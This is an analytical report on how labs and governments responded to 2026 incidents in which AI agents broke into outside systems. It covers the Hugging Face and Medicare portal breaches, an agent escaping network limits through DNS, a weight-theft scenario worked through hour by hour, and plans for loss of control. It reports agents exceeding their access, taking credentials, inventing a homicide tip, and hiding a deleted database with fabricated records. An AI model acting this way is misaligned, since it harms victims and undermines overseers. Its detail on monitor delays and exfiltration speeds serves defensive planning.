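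Wider access made METR's report stronger. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 selected transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. METR substantially revised its report after both return visits.

The agreement on terms also came nine days after OpenAI had found the link to Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI have since accepted embedded assessors, who are outside experts with standing access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed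 scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Standing access should let assessors start sooner, but they can help in an emergency only if the agreed scope covers it.

### OpenAI's new protocol

In August OpenAI announced a protocol for misbehaving models, which adds to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol has four main elements.

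- **Triggers.** OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. Its examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security.
- **Paging.** AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
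- **Pausing.** Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test if nobody answers.
- **Decision rights.** OpenAI will specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart.

The pausing rule is the most important change. In June the default was to continue unless the on-call staff saw a need to stop, but under the new rule they pause when they are uncertain. This suits incidents with unreliable records, since staff will often be unable to prove within half an hour that nothing is wrong.

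OpenAI lists the decisions that need an owner but has not published who owns them. The monitors have up to 30 minutes to notify staff, who then have another 30 to decide, so an hour could pass before a pause even if both meet their targets.

### Testing the protocol against July

If the protocol had been in force in late May, more than six weeks before the breach, the message board and the unauthorised internet access would both have qualified for escalation. The protocol covers employees' observations as well as automated alerts, so the team that noticed this activity would have had somewhere to report it.

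The alert of 27 June is a harder case. It was accurate, so nobody could have shown it to be false, and a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But the responders had attributed it to agents taking a hacking test. Staff could easily class such an alert as a false positive because the behaviour seems normal for the test. OpenAI could prevent this by defining a false positive as an alert about activity that did not happen or that someone had authorised beforehand.

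OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The first breach was at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, early enough for even a slow response to be in time. OpenAI was also still launching new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and a pause would have kept them from joining.

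The claim is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI's own test on an incident it had already investigated. The company says it used what it learned to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. That is sensible, but it makes the incident a rather easy test, and the next one may look different. Warning of "more than a day" also might not have protected other victims. A page early on 10 July would have been too late for a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose application agents had already taken over on 9 July.

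On 19 July the rule would have made a clear difference if OpenAI had rated the alert as severe. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets and five hours before OpenAI began to stop the tests.

The pausing rule largely does not cover the other July failures. It does not specify what staff must understand before they restart, which was the problem on 7 July. OpenAI promises to name someone to approve restarts, but that person also needs a standard, such as requiring an explanation of what the agents were trying to do. The rule also requires staff to pause the "relevant activity", which could mean one test or every copy of the model. In July that difference took up most of a week. OpenAI is developing a tool that can halt tests by type of agent as well as by task. This should help, but only with copies the company knows are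 running.

The protocol also relies mainly on OpenAI's own monitors and employees, although the clearest signal between 13 and 19 July came from the victim. OpenAI's wider governance framework accepts reports from outsiders and the press. A simple addition would be a rule that whenever a company reports an attack by unidentified AI agents, every lab searches its recent runs the same day and tells the victim what it finds. If OpenAI had done this successfully on 16 July, it would have found the link four days sooner and might have shut down the tests before the agents broke into its own research cluster.

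## The Australian Medicare portal and late notice to victims

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into the system behind an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later. The intrusion did little known damage. The case is useful mainly because a minister later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which show nearly step by step how a lab's warning reached a victim.

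### What the agent did

The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Tasks like this train models to find and analyse published information.

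According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on the released documents, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal and found that the server would carry out instructions sent without an account or password through the public reporting page. According to OpenAI's later account, reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

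Outsiders could check little of this because neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. Some of the access may not have been a break-in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a digest of the press coverage, describes an analysis by The Record, which found that an upgrade in March 2025 had opened the portal to guests. The files the agent wrote may have been chart images that the portal creates whenever somebody requests a chart. But The Record published its analysis before OpenAI said that the model had run commands and taken credentials, actions that are harder to explain as ordinary guest use.

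### How the warning travelled

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of old training and evaluation runs begun after the Hugging Face attack. Four weeks later, at 2.42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The five-paragraph email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing.

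Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw on the 15th. The agency also alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security for the government, on the 15th. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator found out nine days after the email. Officials first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until that day's briefing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

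OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to find the intrusion and four more to report it, and another twelve days passed before the two sides talked. Australia was largely responsible for those twelve days, since OpenAI's email had offered a briefing. OpenAI chose poorly in writing to a tip-off inbox, but governments also need to give labs a better address.

The email, which followed four weeks of further investigation, also seems to have contained a significant error. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. The difference mattered in practice to Services Australia because an agency has to replace stolen credentials before somebody uses them.

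OpenAI said it had meant to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice "unacceptable". His deputy, Richard Marles, said Altman had not mentioned the incident when they met earlier in September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

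The same review had found activity at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI notified the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. It said the activity at the institute had not met its disclosure thresholds, because the data appeared to be public and the attempts to get past access controls had failed. OpenAI did not explain the thresholds in its statement.

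### Other intrusions disclosed in 2026

Other labs had similar incidents. The table draws largely on ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

| Developer | What its models did | When it happened | When the public learned | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three outside organisations during security tests | By summer 2026 | Summer 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it |
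| Meta | Broke into one company during a security test | By summer 2026 | A week after Anthropic's disclosure | Meta disclosed it |
| Google | Broke into three companies during security tests | May | By late September, after Meta's disclosure | Google confirmed it after an enquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI | Wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Early September | Reuters reported it; some OpenAI staff had known for weeks |
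| OpenAI | Entered the Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | OpenAI found it in old records; Albanese announced it |
| OpenAI | Used several U.S. government websites in unauthorised ways | Summer 2026 | 25 September | OpenAI found it in its review |
| Anthropic | Sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide | About August | 9 October | Anthropic disclosed it |

The contacts with U.S. government websites were comparatively mild. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys for Education Department data but gathered only public information. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI warned the agencies. On the day OpenAI disclosed these cases, the research lab Transluce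 reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

One contractor, a startup called Irregular, ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let its model reach the internet, and Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic later raised its count to four, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

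One mistake by a contractor can therefore cause intrusions by the models of several rival labs. Each lab sees only its own case, while the contractor knows which customers used the same test environment. Labs' contracts could require a testing company to tell all affected customers on the day it discovers such a fault, and to stop their tests until it has fixed the problem. The contractor's duty engineer also belongs on each lab's emergency contact list.

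### Who could have raised the alarm

Victims were badly placed to start a response. Australian security agencies did not notice the June intrusion, and the government has asked an inquiry to find out why. Even a victim that notices an attack may suspect the wrong party. Open Forum's *Running amok* reports that Hugging Face at first took the July intrusion for a deliberate attack by a frontier lab, presumably a Chinese one.

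The labs had the evidence, but they mostly found it by searching old records. OpenAI is searching records from as far back as November 2025, and was still finding new cases around the start of October, including one at the New South Wales national parks service. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) puts the cost of the search at more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. But he could not say whether customers had used Anthropic's models on those systems, and cited the company's "zero data retention" policy. Such policies protect customers' privacy, but they also make a search of old records much better at finding a lab's own accidents than a customer's attack.

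How a lab classifies an event can decide whether anyone outside hears about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that OpenAI followed a standard security playbook for Hugging Face but treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning model behavior its developer did not intend. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had published the story. For the owner of a website full of unwanted posts, it makes no difference which team at the lab handles the matter. In mid-September OpenAI announced a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, which should narrow the gap between how the two kinds of incident are disclosed if staff apply it to outside victims as well as to research findings.

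There was also no common contact point. After the July attack, The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told the U.S. authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. In Australia, OpenAI wrote to each affected agency separately, on three different dates. The simplest remedy is probably for labs to notify the national CERT or cyber agency at the same time as the victim. The Australian Signals Directorate would then have had the report on 10 September instead of 15 September, and could have called Services Australia about the unopened email.

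### How soon to tell a victim

OpenAI gave uncertainty as its reason for waiting in the Australian case. A lab may not know what its agent did, or whether the agent needed permission to do it. At the Victorian health department, for example, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI said the department's own policies determined whether they should have been able to. The lab cannot settle that question alone, so the uncertainty is a reason to ask the department early.

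Legal exposure gives companies a stronger motive to wait. Albanese said the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and ministers published the company's email. A cautious lawyer would want to finish the investigation before putting anything in writing. But the delay became a large part of the complaint against OpenAI, so waiting may have added to its legal and political trouble. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which would at least end arguments among a lab's lawyers over whether to report.

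A company may also worry that disclosure will help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish a flaw before its owner has fixed it, and Australian officials were anxious that OpenAI might go public before they were ready. But it does not justify withholding a private warning. The flaw in the Medicare portal was still there when Services Australia checked in September, so anyone else who found it could have used it during the four weeks when OpenAI knew about it and its owner did not.

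False alarms are probably the most serious drawback of early notice. Labs search billions of runs, and an agency that received a message about every odd request would soon stop reading them. Services Australia took until the fifth day to confirm one flaw. A workable rule would separate cases by what the agent did. If the agent ran commands, took credentials or wrote files on somebody else's server, the lab would send a short private notice within a day of finding out. The notice would be marked as provisional and give the time of the access and the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions. Failed attempts and doubtful cases could go into a weekly summary. Under this rule, Services Australia would have heard by about 13 August.

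Such a rule doesn't cover the weeks before a lab notices an incident. Orr told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later, Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip, and Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic may have met Orr's standard if it reported the tip soon after finding it, but the police still had false information about a killing for two months.

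### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was not supposed to have internet access found another way to get online. While working on an information-search task, it discovered it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Detection met the target in OpenAI's August protocol, but the stop took about five times the 30 minutes allowed.

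On 25 September, OpenAI published a report on the escape and announced a much broader step, pausing the training of its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on self-improving AI, wrote that all inference for its most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests that part of the shutdown had begun before the announcement. In July, OpenAI had taken days to carry out a stop that broad.

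OpenAI announced the pause in the company's name, though its framework reserves that decision for the chief executive or a designee. No government ordered the pause, and President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it paused because of a gap in its network restrictions. Political pressure may also have affected the timing or scope, since the announcement came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure about U.S. government websites and a day after Albanese's rebuke.

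OpenAI's earlier pause, in late July, had lasted two weeks. This time it set conditions for restarting instead of a date. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming. This is an improvement on the hasty restart of 7 July, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and the safeguards it announced on 18 August had lasted barely a month before an agent got past them. Transluce had also found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. A sound restart rule would require OpenAI to resolve such outside reports first, because an agent that reached the exchange might have used a gap OpenAI had not yet found.

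## A theft of model weights, worked through hour by hour

By early December 2026, no lab or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from a developer that keeps them private. In the closest case, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies in September of using distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which can reproduce some of that model's abilities without a copy of its weights.

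*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, found that the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked and could not be recalled. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared it with researchers. In early 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French AI company, leaked one of Mistral's models.

The lack of a confirmed theft is also weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about. Even theft by a single employee can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. According to the indictment, he began copying files in May 2022, and Google uncovered it in December 2023.

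### RAND's security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the skill, money and people behind an operation. It then defines five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class and all weaker ones:

1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. Criminal groups and insiders
4. Routine operations by leading cyber powers, mainly state agencies
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states

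The 32 experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about what the weaker attackers could do, and generally saw insiders as a significant risk. They disagreed more about the strongest attackers.

Theft is attractive because a thief avoids nearly all the cost of development. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND estimated in 2024 that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

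Labs rarely state which of these attackers they could stop. Anthropic came fairly close in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. It said the protections should stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks recommended RAND's level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research, but these recommendations don't show that Google has reached those levels.

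OpenAI listed hardware-backed security and strong cryptography among its protections in May 2025. It named insider risk as a major concern in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). In November OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to test its defences. These measures are sensible, but outsiders cannot tell from them which attackers would fail. In July, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. The agents started inside the company's network, so the episode is poor evidence about its outer defences, but an insider would start from a similar position.

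### How long copying takes

The copying time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. File sizes are usually in bytes and connection speeds in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so:

time in seconds = size in gigabytes × 8 ÷ speed in gigabits per second

RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes in 2024. The table assumes a model of two terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes.

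| Connection speed (gigabits per second) | Time to copy the whole model | Share copied after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 hours | 1% |
| 1 | 4 hours 27 minutes | 11% |
| 10 | 27 minutes | All of it |
| 100 | Under 3 minutes | All of it |

OpenAI's August protocol gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could finish in less time than that. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights compress well, so a real theft could also be faster than the table suggests.

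A lab can slow a theft by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold its weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. With a limit of 0.1 gigabits per second, a theft that would have taken minutes would take nearly two days. The limit also slows legitimate transfers, and a patient thief may still stay below any alarm threshold for weeks.

### A scenario

The following events are an illustration and did not happen. They rest on these assumptions:

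- The lab's newest model takes up two terabytes, on machines that the lab rents from an American cloud provider.
- At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, one of these machines starts sending data at 1 gigabit per second to an address nobody recognises. The address belongs to a customer of a second cloud provider.
- An alarm goes off at 2.20 a.m., when 7.5% of the model has left.
- Nobody yet knows whether the cause is an intruder, an employee or a mistake.

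The table lists the main decisions over the next three days.

| When | Decision | Who can take it | What they need to know | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Cut outbound connections from the machines that hold weights | The lab's duty engineer, or its cloud provider at the lab's request | Whether anyone planned the transfer | A restarted backup, perhaps a short outage |
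| First hour | Revoke the credentials used for the transfer | The lab's duty engineer | Which people and programs use them | Locked-out staff, failed training runs |
| First hour | Preserve logs and disks | Both cloud providers | Whether the request really comes from the lab | Some storage |
| First day | Suspend the account that received the data | The second cloud provider | The time, size and destination of the transfer | An innocent customer loses service |
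| First day | Call the FBI and CISA | The lab's chief executive or top lawyer, unless they have delegated it | What left, when, and where it went | Officials' time, awkward questions for the lab |
| First three days | Warn other labs and likely targets | The lab, with CISA | What the model can do, and whether the copy is complete | Needless alarm, a fall in the lab's share price |
| First three days | Accuse a foreign state and impose penalties | The president | Who ordered the theft, with strong evidence | A crisis with the wrong country |

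#### The first hour

Labs often move weights for legitimate reasons, such as making a backup or opening a new data centre, so a large transfer is not proof of theft. If the lab keeps a register of planned transfers, the duty engineer can check it in a minute, and software could stop any unlisted transfer without waiting for a person. Without a register, the engineer has to wake colleagues to ask about the transfer while 7.5 gigabytes leave every minute.

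This lab has no register, and nobody answers the phone. The engineer cuts the connection at 2.50 a.m., when just under a fifth of the model has been copied. An incomplete copy usually does not work, so the engineer has probably prevented the theft. If the engineer had waited for a manager to wake up at 7 a.m., the thief would have had the whole model by 6.27.

One person should be able to cut the connection, because doing so by mistake does little harm. Two people should have to agree to dismiss the alarm, since the person on duty could be the thief. The cloud provider also needs a way to confirm who is calling, such as a code agreed beforehand, or an impostor could take a lab offline by reporting a theft that never happened.

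The lab does not need to shut down its public service at this point, unless the intruder is inside the machines that run it. A shutdown would cut off every customer and have no effect on a stolen copy.

#### The first day

By Saturday afternoon the lab knows that somebody used an employee's credentials, but not whether it was the employee. An intruder could have altered the lab's own logs, so investigators ask the cloud provider for its traffic records. From these they learn that on Thursday night another machine, which held a checkpoint from two weeks earlier, sent two terabytes to the same destination. The lab had no alarm on that machine. The checkpoint is almost as capable as the newest model, and the copy is complete.

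The most urgent call is now to the second cloud provider, which may still have the weights on its disks. It should copy the disks before suspending the account, so that investigators can see where the weights went next. But the provider has not confirmed any of the lab's claims, and the thief may have hijacked the account of an innocent customer, such as a hospital. Blocking only the account's outbound traffic for an hour would give the provider time to check, and would do less harm than a suspension if the lab is wrong.

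Labs do not always report intrusions to law enforcement. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. That would be a risky judgement to make within a day of losing a model's weights. Unlike the lab, the FBI can also require American providers to preserve records while investigators seek a court order, and a late call delays that step.

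#### The first three days

On Monday the second provider's disks show that the thief sent the weights on to a privately owned machine abroad, so cutting off accounts can no longer bring the copy under control.

The lab now has to decide whom to warn. A public announcement would reveal to the thief how much the lab knows, so it makes sense to warn CISA and other labs privately first. If the thief got in through software that several labs use, those labs may be the next targets, so sending them the technical details quickly matters more than polishing the report.

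Researchers will also want their outbound connections back. OpenAI restarted on 7 July before it understood what its agents were doing, which is a good reason for the chief executive to insist on an explanation of how the thief got in before agreeing. Revoking one employee's credentials will not keep the thief out if the thief has others.

### What cloud providers can see and do

The lab's cloud provider can see how much data leaves each machine and where it goes, but usually not what the data is, because the traffic is encrypted. The provider that rents machines to the thief sees a customer steadily using a few dozen chips, much like a legitimate business running a freely published model. That provider would see the same thing if the model had copied itself onto those machines.

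The lab could give providers a digital fingerprint of the stolen files to search for, but the match would fail if the thief had changed the files at all. Providers would also have to scan their customers' disks, which many customers would refuse. Confidential computing shields data even while a chip is processing it, and the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put it among the top ten priorities in AI security. It can protect a lab's weights from theft, but a thief who rents machines with this feature can also use it to hide a stolen copy from the provider.

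Automated checks might find some copies without exposing customers' data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes software that looks for signs of misuse by customers whose prompts OpenAI does not retain, and passes on only limited safety signals. A cloud provider could in principle search for stolen weights in a similar way, using software that reports only a match. A thief with full control of a rented machine could probably interfere with the check, so it would mostly catch careless thieves.

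#### Contracts and privacy law

Contracts are a fairly small obstacle to cutting off a thief's cloud access. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, lets the company suspend an account immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to others.

Sharing information is harder. The U.S. Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud providers from disclosing the contents of customers' files without consent or a warrant. It makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but a lab could rarely show on the first day that a theft of weights qualifies. A provider may give account records, such as a customer's name and payment details, to the lab or another private company, but it normally needs a legal order or an emergency before giving them to the government. European privacy law and the provider's own promises to customers may be stricter.

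A thief who loses one account can open another with a different provider, so providers have to alert each other quickly. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that an OpenAI plan from April 2026 called for a real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers would share information about threats and deploy urgent protections. But a lab may hesitate to give details of a stolen model to Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which rent out computers and also develop competing models.

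#### Rules on who may rent chips

In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. It had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

A newer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has since 19 November required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. Data centres must also investigate their customers, including any indirect owners. Those already serving such companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face export restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

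The government wrote this rule to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented American chips, and its threshold is too high to catch most thieves. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 of them. The stolen model in the scenario would fit on about 30, so a Chinese company could run more than 20 copies without reaching the threshold at a data centre with no other customers from these countries. The rule may still help indirectly, because a data centre that has to find out who owns its customers is more likely to notice a front company.

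#### OpenAI's proposal for inference providers

An inference provider hosts and runs AI models, whether or not it developed them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, asks governments to require inference providers to secure the systems they control. Developers, users, and companies that offer AI applications would have the same duty for their own systems.

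This would address a weakness, since a lab that lets another company run its model no longer guards every copy itself. The Mistral leak, for example, came from a customer. But a provider could secure its systems perfectly and still rent them to a thief, so governments would also need to require providers to check who their customers are, answer urgent requests at night and preserve evidence.

### When a copy is gone

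Finding out who has the model is mainly a job for the FBI and intelligence agencies. Gekker and colleagues report that the U.S. government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations but finds it harder to prove its case in public, so the accused state can plausibly deny involvement.

The government's next step is less clear because, according to Gekker and colleagues, the United States has not declared how it would respond to a theft of weights, and no office is in charge of deciding. They recommend a detailed internal strategy, most of it classified, and a short public statement that leaves the exact response open. The options include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. They acknowledge that calling model weights a strategic asset could also draw attention to them as a target.

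Diplomacy is unlikely to get the weights back, because nobody could verify that a state had deleted every copy, but it might discourage the state from publishing the model, passing it to others or stealing the next one. That would still help a lot, since a model held by one intelligence agency is probably less dangerous than one that anybody can download.

The November rule also removed an export-control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created but the government never enforced. Prosecutors can still charge thieves under hacking, espionage and trade-secret laws, but officials have lost one possible basis for acting against foreign companies that receive stolen weights.

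Denying the thief computing power works best against someone who wants to run the model at scale. Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. A strong model that its developer had not yet released might be an exception. But an intelligence agency looking for software flaws needs far fewer chips and can use its own. Cloud providers can therefore do more against criminals than against states.

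Warning defenders does not depend on knowing who the thief is, so the lab can immediately send out any warnings it prepared in advance.

### Is response worth the effort?

There is a strong case for spending almost everything on prevention, because a thief can copy weights in minutes, the theft can go undiscovered for months, and nobody can recall a copy. RAND's report leaves planning for the aftermath of a theft outside its scope. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted placed tamper-resistant hardware for weights and confidential computing in their top ten for importance.

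But no lab can yet rely on prevention alone. RAND concluded in 2024 that adequate security would require far more investment than labs seemed likely to make, and noted that even American intelligence agencies had suffered severe breaches. A lab that cannot keep out the most capable states needs a plan for responding if one of them steals its model weights.

Some preventive measures also help mainly by giving people time to respond. In the scenario, a slow connection and an engineer willing to cut it saved the newest model. The lab lost the older checkpoint because nobody had put an alarm on the machine that held it, and more response staff would not have prevented the loss.

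The steps after the first day would probably prevent much less harm. Suspending accounts might delay a criminal for a few days but would barely affect a state with its own data centres. Most of the budget should therefore go on protecting the weights and on alarms for every machine that holds a copy. Emergency contacts, draft warnings and agreements to preserve evidence cost so little by comparison that a lab should have them even if they prevent only a small part of the harm.

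## Published plans for a model its developer cannot switch off

Between July 2025 and May 2026, researchers published four plans for an emergency in which a model runs on machines its developer does not control. All four recommend that labs and governments prepare, but they define loss of control differently, and none is detailed enough for a duty officer to follow.

Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND, divide the work into detection, escalation and containment. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, grade how badly people have lost control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapt a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to watch for signs of attack.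 Gruetzemacher asks first whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

| | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is loss of control? | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, with potentially catastrophic results | Three degrees, from an accident that is easy to contain to human extinction | The operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what the system does | Nobody controls the system, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
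| What triggers a response? | Governments and developers still have to agree on criteria | No trigger; damage of about $1.4 billion separates minor cases from serious ones | Six warning levels, based on seven kinds of behaviour | Damage about as great as the countermeasures would cause |
| Who is in charge? | Developers prepare containment; governments help set criteria and receive reports | Nobody named | Nobody named | A higher authority for each harsher step |
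| What are the steps? | Detect, escalate, contain | Limit in advance where a system works and what it can do there | Watch for the behaviours and raise the warning level | Contain, neutralise, recover |
| What is the evidence? | Research on warning signs such as deception and self-copying | 130 publications | Four closed meetings, interviews, two tabletop exercises and published cases | Earlier research and comparisons with nuclear strategy, stock markets and reactors |

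### How serious is it?

Stix and colleagues wanted a scale that would stop officials from treating every misbehaving chatbot as a catastrophe. They found 40 scenarios of lost control in the literature, but only 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. They scored each one from 0 to 100 for severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and for persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using estimated economic damage for both:

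score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

"Strict" loss of control means human extinction, which scores 100. The line between "Deviation", the mildest degree, and "Bounded" loss of control is at 62, or about $1.4 billion, a figure taken from a 2011 U.S. government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.

One weakness of the scale in an emergency is that both scores come from the same dollar estimate, so the persistence score adds no information. A copy that nobody can find but that has done no damage yet would get a low persistence score, although it might be very hard to stop. The 12 scenarios also start at $30 billion, so none is a Deviation, the category where all the publicly known incidents of 2026 probably belong.

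Tkeshelashvili and colleagues base their levels on the model's behaviour instead of on damage. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. At Level 1, researchers see these only in tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes a pattern across several products. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and countermeasures do not work.

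This helps because people can observe behaviour before they know how much harm it has done. But the levels mix the state of the whole industry with the seriousness of a single case, and it is unclear how many of a level's conditions must hold. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database and invented more than 4,000 user records to hide it. According to the paper, that case showed three of its indicators. On a loose reading it would count as Level 4, one step below the top, although people contained it quickly.

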